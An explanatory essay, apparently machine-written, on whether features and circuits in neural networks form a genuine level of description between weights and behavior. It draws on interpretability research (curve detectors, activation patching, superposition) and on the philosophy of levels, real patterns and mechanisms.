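# Features and circuits as a level of description between a neural network's weights and its behavior

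## What features, circuits and motifs are

An artificial neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network does a task well, such as labeling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Engineers can run this procedure without knowing how the resulting network does the task. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to work this out by examining the trained network's internals.

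A trained network can be described by listing all its weights or by recording what it does with each input. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) proposed a description between the two. They divided a network into *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents; *circuits*, which are groups of features and the weighted connections between them; and *motifs*, which are patterns that recur across circuits. Whether these are the right parts is still unsettled. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists how to divide networks into interpretable parts as one of the field's core open problems.

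### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output is the neuron's activation. The cut-off at zero is called ReLU, and some networks use other rules instead. An active neuron excites the neuron it feeds if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before.

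On any input, the activations of a layer with n neurons form a vector, a list of n numbers that defines a point in n-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as 0.8 of one and 0.6 of another. A direction's activation on an input is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by that neuron's share in the mixture. A single neuron is the simplest direction, with a share of 1 for itself and 0 for the rest. Directions matter because the properties a network represents don't have to match its neurons one for one.

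Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the current vector x at each position, so that x becomes x + layer(x). This running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An MLP block works on each position separately and contains ordinary neurons. A last step turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed this way of analyzing transformers on very small models that had attention layers but no MLP blocks. A researcher using it can choose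 whole heads, whole MLP blocks, single neurons or directions in the residual stream as the parts of a circuit.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues make three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that researchers can study and understand them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study and understand just as rigorously. The third, which they call universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. If these claims hold, researchers can describe a network in terms of its features and the weighted connections between them, and a catalogue made for one network would also serve for others.

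The essay's glossary defines a feature as a function that gives one number for each input. Every neuron and every direction fits this definition, so it rules out very little. The more substantive claim is that features are typically *meaningful*, in that they respond to a property of the input that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Some neurons clearly don't meet this standard. One neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied most of the essay's examples, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually. This is a large part of why the essay counts directions, and not only neurons, as features. Olah and colleagues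 attribute the mixing of meanings to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

The connections in a circuit can be calculated from the network's weights. If W is the table of weights between two adjacent layers, u is a direction in the earlier layer, and v is a direction in the later one, then the weight of the connection from u to v is u W vᵀ. This is the sum of all the entries of W, each multiplied by its sending neuron's share in u and its receiving neuron's share in v. When u and v are single neurons, the result is the entry of W that connects them.

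Olah and colleagues borrowed the word "motif" from systems biology for abstract patterns, such as detecting two cases separately and then merging them. They guessed that motifs may matter more than individual circuits in the long run, though motifs are not among the three claims.

They called their claims speculative and compared them with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. In 2020 the group also had stronger evidence for some of their claims than for others. To support the claim that features are meaningful, they could cite thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. In his 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. They said they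 had only anecdotal evidence for universality.

They also meant the claims to be both empirical, about what networks are like, and normative, about how it is useful to understand them. Features could be a useful vocabulary for studying networks even if networks are not organized by features, just as "sunrise" is a useful word even though the sun does not rise. Showing that features are useful therefore does not prove the empirical claim.

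### The curve detector

The group wrote a series of three articles about a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, a layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. It responds most strongly to one orientation and less as the curve rotates away from it. Together, the ten neurons cover the full range of orientations, apart from some gaps that other neurons help to fill.

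*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested the label "curve detector" on one of the ten neurons. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves of an opposing orientation and images with no curve. Images that made the neuron fire strongly were reliably curves, but strong firing is very rare. The neuron is active in 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the images that activate it did not look like curves to Cammarata. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's average output. The researchers attribute the rest to labeling errors and misfires, and they did find subtle curves in many of the images on a closer look. Still, "curve detector" describes the neuron's strongest activations better than its activity as a whole.

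In its simplest form, the circuit behind these neurons spans two layers. Most of the input comes from line detectors and early, simpler curve detectors in the layer before mixed3b. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every place in an image, and the link between two neurons is a small grid of weights, here five by five, with one weight for each position in a window. In the link from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. An early detector that matches the tangent at any point of the curve therefore excites the later neuron. Links from early detectors of the opposed orientation have negative weights along the curve, so a curve that bends the other way inhibits the neuron all along its length. The same arrangement, rotated,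 recurs across the family.

To check that they had understood the algorithm, the researchers rebuilt it. Olah describes a small program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, from edge detectors up to curve detectors, without copying the trained values. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the rebuilt curve neurons with the originals on synthetic curves and found that they approximate the originals across a range of radii and orientations. But the rebuilt version, which has around 50,000 weights, is less robust to changes of color and texture, and the original has many smaller weights whose role the group did not understand.

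The list of weights is a complete description of the network. Anyone with the list, an image and a computer can calculate every neuron's activation and the final label exactly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this calculation the "straightforward explanation" and observes that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. But it is usually a poor explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The list doesn't show which 25 numbers trace a curve, or that ten neurons are rotated copies of one design. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program but still treats them as the fundamental thing to understand, which is in tension with the claim that features are the fundamental unit.

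The network's output is at the opposite end from its weights. InceptionV1 sorts images into categories, around a hundred of which are kinds of dog, and its training labels don't include curves. Someone who saw only the label the network gave each image could learn a good deal about its mistakes but would have no reason to suspect that it contained curve detectors.

In this circuit, early detectors along the curve's tangents excite the neuron, and opposed ones inhibit it. From this one-sentence description we can predict, for example, that reversing the signs of the inhibitory weights should make the neuron begin to fire for curves that bend the wrong way. Olah and colleagues consider statements about circuits falsifiable because they lead to such predictions about the effects of editing weights.

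The circuit description is short because it leaves things out. The researchers computed the five-by-five grid by multiplying two successive sets of weights and ignoring the ReLU between them, rather than reading it directly from the stored weights. They also left out the many weak connections to other features. Explaining curve detection by this circuit assumes that these omissions make little difference. Naming the parts also takes judgment. One neuron in the layer after mixed3b looks like an upward-facing curve detector with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. The images that activate it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a tilted circle detector. They offer it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

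### Ablation and patching

The curve circuit is near the input of a fairly small vision network, where people can read the weights directly. In larger networks, researchers rely heavily on interventions, in which they change something inside the network while it runs and observe what happens to the output.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation. Olah gives an example in which InceptionV1 misclassified animals facing right after researchers removed its detector for right-facing heads and necks. The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it has no special meaning for most components and can push the network into states that never occur in normal use. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on some other input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics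 are not Robust* (2024) explains that these two methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. For example, mean ablation over a set of English sentences that all pose the same puzzle removes the details of each sentence but keeps the information that it is in English.

Patching makes a more selective change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component, such as an MLP block's output, with the saved activation. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about the landmark. Patching components that represent only that the text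 is English, or that it states a location, has no effect, because the prompts share those properties. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out the components that deal with language.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from the altered run into the original run tests whether the component is necessary for the behavior, while copying from the original run into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Suppose that component C responds only when A and B are both active. Corrupting A alone breaks the behavior, but restoring A alone while B is still corrupted does not bring it back. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough, and corrupting A alone does no damage because B still activates C. Patching one component at a time in only one direction would therefore,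 in one of these two cases, identify C but miss both A and B. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds that results depend on the replacement value, the measure of output and the reference inputs, and that experimenters often leave these choices implicit.

### Micro, meso and macro

Features and circuits lie between single weights and the behavior of a whole network, a range one might call the mesoscale, or middle scale. Neuroscientists have used the term in much the same way. Dean (2017), in *Inferring Mesoscale Models of Neural Computation*, defines a mesoscale theory as a bridge between theories of cells and molecules and theories of cognition and behavior. He compares this to computing, where programmers think in terms of stacks and caches and seldom about transistors. He says such a model should use the recorded activity of some neurons and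 a map of the connections to predict the activity of other neurons, ideally all the way from the senses to the muscles.

Other neuroscientists define the scales differently. Those who map the brain's wiring call a map "nanoscale" when it shows individual neurons and their synapses, and *Rethinking scale in network neuroscience* (2025) contrasts such maps with mesoscale and macroscale ones. By that convention, a neuron-by-neuron diagram of the curve circuit would be nanoscale, the finest of the three.

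Olah's own usage is closer to this. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) places features, parameters and circuits together at the "microscopic" scale and expects larger structures above them. It compares the study of circuits to the anatomy of tiny veins, and wonders whether networks also have something like a heart or a respiratory system. On this plan, researchers would eventually work mostly in higher-level terms and keep circuits as a foundation for checking them, much as mathematicians could trace a theorem back to axioms but rarely do. The earlier essay *Zoom In* had also suggested a microscopic scale, both in its title and by likening the study of circuits to the move from zoology to cell biology.

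These accounts need not conflict on any fact, because "mesoscale" is relative to the two ends a writer chooses. Circuits fall in the middle of a scale that runs from single weights to the whole model's behavior, but at the bottom for someone who groups them with weights and looks for organs above them. A description is also not explanatory just because it falls in the middle.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, list neurons, features, circuits, the geometry of whole populations of neurons and the dynamics of their activity as candidate objects of explanation. They complain that researchers tend to assume a phenomenon is organized at whatever level their method happened to give good results, and they want the choice of object treated as a hypothesis. For features, circuits and motifs, the hypothesis is that they form a level of their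 own, at which one can explain and predict what a network does without going back to every weight. The alternative is that they are a convenient way of talking about the weights, and that only the weights explain what the network does.

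## What makes a level of description genuine

Choosing between these two possibilities requires a standard for what counts as a level. *Levels* (Craver, 2015) notes that scientists and philosophers use the word for sizes, sciences, theories, stages of processing and much else, and Craver warns that it is easy to lose track of what carries over from one use to another. Some philosophers doubt that nature has levels at all, as in Angela Potochnik's chapter "Our World Isn't Organized into Levels", in a volume on levels of organization by Brooks, DiFrisco and Wimsatt. Four accounts are precise enough to provide tests that a description of a neural network could pass or fail.

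### Four accounts of levels

For the philosopher William Wimsatt, levels are the scales at which nature is most orderly. In the *Size levels* section of his essay, Craver explains this idea with a graph that Wimsatt drew in 1976. The graph plots how regular and predictable things are against how big they are. It peaks at single atoms, which behave very regularly, and falls off for things somewhat larger or smaller. More peaks follow at larger sizes, each lower and wider than the last, and these peaks are the levels. Craver stresses that the graph is an empirical hypothesis, so evidence could count against it. The matching hypothesis for a neural network would be that features and circuits behave more predictably than other groupings of neurons.

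In *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, Wimsatt (1994) also proposes robustness as a criterion for deciding which things are real. Something is robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. If three independent methods each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. This calculation fails if the methods share a source of error, and Wimsatt warns that such dependence is often well hidden. For example, the designers of new IQ tests chose questions partly for their agreement with older tests, so the agreement between old and new tests proved little.

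One of his cases is the mesosome, which biologists once took for a new organelle in bacteria. They saw it under a variety of treatments, but its size and number varied with how they prepared the sample, which should not happen with a real organelle. By the mid-1980s they practically had a recipe for making mesosomes appear or disappear, and they had strong evidence that the preparation itself was folding the cell membrane inward. Researchers have a similar reason to worry if the number and kind of features they find in a network depend on the settings of their analysis.

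Craver's own levels consist of mechanisms and their working parts. In 2007 he proposed a test for working parts called mutual manipulability, which is summarized in *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*. Changing the part must change what the whole does, and vice versa. In InceptionV1, removing the curve detectors should affect how the network classifies curved objects, and giving the network curved objects to classify should affect the detectors' activations. Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that nobody can manipulate a whole and its part independently, as an ideal intervention requires. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* responds by treating matched experiments in both directions as evidence that a part is relevant. The part is relevant because it lies, roughly speaking, on a causal path between the mechanism's input and its output.

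Levels of this kind can differ between parts of a single system. In the essay's section *Parts and wholes*, Craver observes that the visual cortex has a type of organization and that he knows of nothing like it in the amygdala, and he concludes that different brain regions have different levels. A network could likewise have a clear middle level in its curve-detecting layers and none elsewhere.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett explored what it takes for beliefs to be real, using pictures made of 900 black and white dots. A program had printed each row by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, so that each picture showed five black bars, with some random noise added. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer when there is little noise, but with enough noise the list becomes so long that the rule saves nothing.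 By Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found that description.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, shows how to count the bits. The total length of a description is

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the model M and L(D | M) is the length of the corrections that turn the model's predictions into the actual data D. He compares three models of the 16-bit string 0110111001101110. "Repeat 01" costs 2 bits but gets 10 positions wrong, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111" costs 8 bits and gets 2 positions wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the string costs 16. (He charges one bit per error and ignores the cost of the word "repeat".) The second model wins, but the string is actually 01101110 written twice, so a model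 that he does not list would need only 8 bits. A description can therefore capture a real pattern without being the best one available, and Gładziejewski notes that no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest.

Compression matters to Dennett because it goes with prediction. People who use a real pattern to bet on what comes next will do better than chance. He remarks that nobody has gotten rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, though people have by selling them to others.

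We also need to know how much detail an explanation may leave out, which we can't learn from a description's being short or picking out a working part. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, answers this with the idea of conditional irrelevance. Let H be the high-level variables, L the low-level details and E what we want to explain. L is conditionally irrelevant to E, given H, if changes to L that are consistent with H's value make no difference to E. For example, the speeds of a gas's molecules affect the force on its container, but for a given pressure it doesn't matter which molecule has which speed. High-level variables that meet this condition screen off the details. *Autonomy generalised* develops the idea to allow partial screening off, where some details still matter.

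Woodward was responding to critics of his broader approach, which defines causes by what would happen under interventions. One such critique, *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016), argues that the approach either confines explanations to low levels or recommends ones so high that they are almost vacuous. The second failure could occur with an explanation like "The neuron fired because its input was sufficient to make it fire," which screens off every detail of the input but predicts nothing. So screening off is worth little without compression and prediction.

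### The five tests

Together, the four accounts support five demands on a description that claims to be a level of its own.

| Test | What the description must do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Describe and predict the system more briefly than a part-by-part list, counting the cost of errors | Dennett; Gładziejewski |
| Intervention | Name parts whose alteration changes the system's behavior as the description predicts | Craver; Woodward |
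| Screening off | Omit only details that make no further difference once its own variables have their values | Woodward |
| Uniqueness | Be the only description that the evidence and the criteria in use support | Wimsatt, indirectly; Dennett disagrees |
| Recurrence | Pick out parts that turn up again under other methods, in other training runs and in other networks | Wimsatt |

Wimsatt supports uniqueness only indirectly. If several independent methods lead to the same parts, the most likely reason is that the parts are there, but he does not claim that a system has only one correct set of parts. The recurrence test also stretches his criterion, because he wrote about several ways of detecting the same thing, whereas universality is the claim that different networks contain similar features and circuits. A circuit that exists in only one network would still be real, but a vocabulary based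 on such circuits would not help researchers study other networks.

Kästner and Crook apply two of these accounts to neural networks in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They treat any non-random arrangement inside a network as a pattern in Dennett's sense, and so as a candidate component. A candidate counts as a functional component only if it is a robust pattern, in Wimsatt's phrase, that underlies or maintains the system's behavior. On this view, candidates are easy to find, and most of the work is determining which ones are functional components.

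All five tests allow for degrees. For example, a description can save a few bits or many, and it can screen off most details but not all.

### A glider, cell by cell

Dennett's main example of a higher level comes from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. The whole physics of this world is one rule, which determines each cell's next state from how many of its eight neighbors are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. Otherwise, it is off at the next step.

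A glider is a group of five "on" cells that changes shape and, after four steps, has its original shape again, one cell further down and one cell further right:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

Suppose a single glider is crossing an otherwise empty grid of 100 by 100 cells. Describing one moment cell by cell takes 10,000 bits. Listing only the positions of the five "on" cells takes 70 bits, at 14 bits per position. Describing the pattern as a glider takes 18 bits: 14 for the position of its three-by-three box, 2 for its direction (one of four diagonals) and 2 for its shape (one of four). We also need 36 bits to define a glider by its four shapes, leaving aside the instructions for rotating them, but we have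 to store these only once. With ten gliders on the grid, the list of "on" cells takes 700 bits, while the list of gliders takes 216, including the four shapes.

The saving in prediction is larger. To find out where the glider will be after 40 steps, we could apply the rule to all 10,000 cells 40 times, which takes 400,000 applications. Applying it only to the 25 cells in and around the glider at each step takes 1,000. Someone who knows how gliders move can divide 40 by 4 and move the glider ten cells down and ten cells to the right.

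The glider also passes the intervention test. If we move it one cell to the right at the start, it arrives one cell further to the right. If we instead turn off the topmost cell of the starting shape, the pattern becomes a six-cell ring within three steps and never moves again.

A glider's position and direction screen off its shape. Four different arrangements of cells fit the same position and direction, but with any of them the box moves exactly ten cells each way in 40 steps. A count of the "on" cells in each three-by-three block of the grid is a middle-sized description but not a level, because it doesn't screen off the arrangement of the cells. The count is much shorter than the full list, and its blocks are as large as a glider. But five "on" cells can be arranged in a block in 126 ways, only 16 of which are gliders, so we can't predict from the number 5 what will happen next.

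The rule for cells has no exceptions, but stray debris can break a glider, so statements about gliders need a qualification such as "provided nothing gets in the way". Dennett accepts this loss of accuracy because describing the pattern in terms of gliders makes it possible to predict what will happen without working out every cell.

He also asks, without insisting on an answer, whether a glider really moves or whether there are only cells that switch on and off in turn. Both descriptions give the same state for every cell. The compression and intervention tests do not show which is correct, and it is not clear that the question needs an answer.

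### The argument for a middle level

The case for treating features and circuits as a level of their own has two premises:

1. A description that passes the five tests is a genuine level of description.
2. Features and circuits pass the five tests.
3. Therefore, features and circuits form a genuine level of description.

The second premise is the disputed one, and only evidence about actual networks can decide it. Even if it is false, networks could still have a middle level. Some other vocabulary might pass the test that features and circuits fail, as gliders do in the case of block counts.

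The first premise, that a genuine level has to be unique, is also disputed. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a noisy series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is harder to use, but he expects errors only 5% of the time. Both make money, because Brown is more accurate and Jones can place more bets, and Dennett sees no reason to call only one of their patterns real. He says the same about two interpretations of a person's beliefs that both predict well over the long run but disagree in some crucial cases. There may be no deeper fact about which is correct. By this reasoning, a network could have two different decompositions into features, both of them real.

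A realist about mechanisms will demand more than this, because you can't tell from a pattern alone what produced it. Dennett himself gives an example. He made a second set of pictures by scattering black dots around five evenly spaced centers, then repeatedly picking three neighboring dots at random and giving them all the majority color. The result looks much like the bars in the first set, although he used no rule about blocks of ten. Dennett thinks it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe both sets as bars. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, as Dennett presents him, holds that beliefs are real only if there is a matching pattern of structures in the brain.

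Dennett accepts rival descriptions of beliefs, but rival descriptions of circuits are harder to accept, because circuits are supposed to be structures inside the network. If two researchers claim that different sets of neurons compute the answer, they disagree about what produces it, even if both circuits predict it equally well. It seems reasonable to use the uniqueness test to separate a stronger claim from a weaker one. A description that passed only the other four tests would be a real pattern in Dennett's sense, but to call it *the* mechanism behind a behavior, a researcher would also have to rule out its rivals.

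*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* rejects the search for the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only proper level for a mechanism. The paper recommends judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and how well they do so may depend on the purpose. This approach is convincing when one decomposition is nested inside another, as molecules are inside cells. It helps less when two equally fine-grained decompositions assign the same job to different parts.

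In *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, Goedecke applies the full range of positions Dennett discusses to the concepts researchers find in language models. These concepts might correspond one to one with something in the weights. They might have no such counterpart but still be useful enough for prediction and control to count as real. Their usefulness might be all that matters, or they might be illusions that a better theory will replace. Goedecke does not choose among these positions, and points out that the same uncertainty about human beliefs has not stopped anyone from studying people.

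### A lookup table and a reordered network

Two thought experiments help show what the tests can and cannot detect. A language model that has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and reads 1,000 tokens at a time has 50,000^1,000 possible inputs, or about 10^4,699. Suppose a table had one row for each input, listing the scores the model would give to every possible next token. Nobody could build such a table, but it would behave exactly like the model.

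The table has no middle level. Only a row connects each input to its output, so there is no step to ablate and no feature that many rows share. Editing a row changes the answer to only one input. The table doesn't compress anything either. Its rows are like the names in a system Dennett considers in a footnote, which describes pictures by giving each one a proper name. The system looks efficient for six pictures, but names for every possible 900-dot picture would need up to 900 bits each, as many as the pictures themselves.

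However, the table and the model produce the same outputs, so their outputs are equally compressible, and the model is itself a far shorter description of them. Someone who looked only at behavior would find the same patterns in both. The compression test is therefore evidence for a middle level only if researchers apply it to what happens inside the system and back it up with interventions.

Someone could still claim to find features in the table. Goedecke compares such claims to saying that the sequence 0, 0, 0, 0, … encodes the prime numbers because one can pick out the entries at prime-numbered positions. The information about primes is in the rule for picking entries, not in the zeros. He advises against trusting a pattern in a model unless boosting or reducing it changes what the model does. The table contains nothing that could be boosted this way.

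The other thought experiment starts from a network and shuffles the neurons in one of its layers, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. Let W₁ and b be the weights and biases that lead into the layer, W₂ the weights that lead out of it, and P the matrix that does the shuffling. The output is unchanged:

W₂Pᵀ max(0, PW₁x + Pb) = W₂ max(0, W₁x + b)

The equation holds because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and Pᵀ puts the neurons back in their old order. A layer of only ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. The weights of the original and shuffled networks can differ in almost every entry, but their circuits are identical except for how the neurons are numbered. The strength of the connection between two directions, u W vᵀ, also stays the same if we shuffle the entries of u and v to match.

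Two circuits that differ only in how their neurons are numbered perform the same computation, so they should not be described as different mechanisms. The uniqueness and recurrence tests must therefore ignore numbering, and two researchers who find the same circuit under different neuron numbers agree.

A genuine level of description between weights and behavior must be finer than behavior, because a model and a lookup table can behave alike but work differently. It must also be coarser than weights, because shuffling the neurons changes the weights but not the mechanism. Descriptions in terms of features and circuits can meet both conditions, so they are the right kind of description, but this doesn't show that any particular circuit is correct.

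### Marr's levels and Dennett's stances

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analyzing any information-processing system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it might represent them as decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when necessary. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits carry out these steps. Marr's levels are kinds of question about one system, whereas Craver's are wholes and parts, so something's level in one scheme does not determine its level in the other.

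Features resemble the representations in an algorithm, and circuits its steps, which suggests that they describe a network at the algorithmic level. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give reasons to study models at this level. They argue that whether a test measures a capacity such as understanding other minds depends on the algorithms and representations behind the answers, and not only on the answers. They also warn against what they call the re-description fallacy. Describing a language model as a sequence of matrix multiplications is accurate, but it cannot settle a debate about which causal mechanisms produce the model's behavior.

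He et al. assign circuits to the implementation level instead. In their grammar example, "it first locates the sentence subject" belongs to an algorithmic account, while "here is a set of neurons encoding the number of the subject" belongs to an implementational one. They think that most interpretability research so far has been about implementation. Vilas, Adolfi et al. (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, similarly treat neurons, circuits and modules as different degrees of abstraction within the implementation level.

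The curve circuit can be described as either an algorithm or an implementation. "Add up the evidence for tangents to the curve and subtract the evidence for the opposite curve" is an algorithm, and a program written by hand could follow it. "These neurons in mixed3b, joined to those by this grid of weights" is an implementation of it. The reordering example helps to separate the two, because shuffling the neurons changes which neuron does what but not the algorithm. Part of the disagreement also comes from what writers count as implementation. He and colleagues count neurons. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, uses the term for the transformer architecture and the hardware that runs it, which he considers well understood, so a network's learned representations belong to a higher level.

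Dennett describes three ways to predict a system: applying the laws that govern its smallest parts (the *physical stance*), assuming that its parts do what they are for (the *design stance*), or treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals (the *intentional stance*). For a neural network, the arithmetic of the weights corresponds to the physical stance, while features and circuits belong to the design stance, as do gliders in the Game of Life.

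Kästner and Crook describe a case in which design-stance reasoning would have worked well. The image model CLIP labeled an apple as a phone when someone stuck a piece of paper with the word "phone" to the apple. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this weakness. But researchers found that CLIP has neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and anyone who knows this can predict the mistake.

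The design stance can apply to these neurons even though nobody designed them. Dennett applies it to regularities that persist because they work well, such as the aerodynamics of birds' wings, which evolved without any representation of the principles involved. Training plausibly produces regularities of the same type. Dennett ranks the stances by reliability, and where physical and design predictions conflict, he trusts the physical ones. The physical stance also requires the most calculation, often more than anyone can carry out.

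Both groups that recommend Marr's scheme want researchers to work at several levels at once. He et al. ask each study to state which level its main claim is about, and they expect findings at one level to narrow the options at the others. Knowing what a system is for makes some algorithms implausible, and knowing its parts rules out others. Vilas et al. object that many studies find a component that affects a behavior without saying what the component does. They also object that researchers usually choose between neurons, circuits and modules by following earlier studies, without arguing that the chosen parts are the right ones.

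Vilas and colleagues support this with examples from neuroscience. Scientists had long known which brain circuits help process speech, but they understood what each structure does only after someone proposed the steps of the computation. Attempts to map the brain's wiring in full detail and work upward from there have disappointed, partly because neural parts rarely match cognitive functions one to one. Researchers can record and change every part of an artificial network, which should make working upward easier, but they still need a hypothesis about what the parts are doing. Those who studied the curve circuit had one from the start.

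*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* adds that treating mechanism and behavior as separate subjects is misleading. A mechanism is always a mechanism *for* something, so researchers first have to establish what the system does. They can then carefully study unusual cases and typical breakdowns to find out which algorithms are compatible with its behavior.

Kelly thinks that nobody has yet identified the right level of description for language models, and he considers three existing accounts. The first treats a model as a predictor of the next token, which is true but describes the goal of training rather than the system that training produces. The second treats it as a collection of circuits. Kelly accepts that circuits are real and have causal effects, but each one explains a particular behavior, and he thinks a complete catalogue of them would no more be a theory of the model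 than a parts list is a theory of an engine. The third treats the model as something like a mind, which in his view covers the whole system but gives no mechanism. Kelly proposes that language models are large systems of "representational compression", and he presents this as an outline of what a theory would have to explain.

His complaint is that circuits cover too little, not that they are wrong about what they cover. On Craver's account, a circuit could be a genuine lower level of one mechanism even if nobody had a theory of the whole network. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, likewise describes neural networks as nested mechanisms, in which practical considerations and the interests of those asking determine how far down an explanation goes. But *Zoom In* makes the broader claim that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks in general. To support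 it, researchers would have to show that features and circuits pass the tests across most of what a network does, not only in the behaviors that were easiest to analyze.

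## Superposition and the definition of a feature

The curve detectors are easy to describe because each one is a single neuron with a single meaning, unlike InceptionV1's polysemantic cat-and-car neuron. Olah and colleagues generated images that strongly excite that neuron and found a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle property that cats and cars share. Neuroscientists usually call this kind of response "mixed selectivity", as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes.

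Another neuron in the same network may show how such mixtures arise. In the layer mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no pure car detector and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so an inability to tell them apart can't explain the mixing. Olah and colleagues think the mixing saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs don't appear together, a later layer can still determine which was present. A description in terms of directions could follow the car signal after mixed4c, which a neuron-by-neuron description could not do.

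### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show how this works. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each of which stands for one feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover the original:

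h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the weight matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the smaller space. Training reduces the squared differences between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

For two directions of length 1, the inner product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if they point away from each other. When feature i has the value 1 and all the others are absent, the error is

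Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(Wᵢ·Wᵢ + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all the other features. The part before the plus sign is the error in reproducing feature i. The rest is interference, which consists of false readings for absent features. If a network has more features than dimensions, it has to either leave some out or accept interference.

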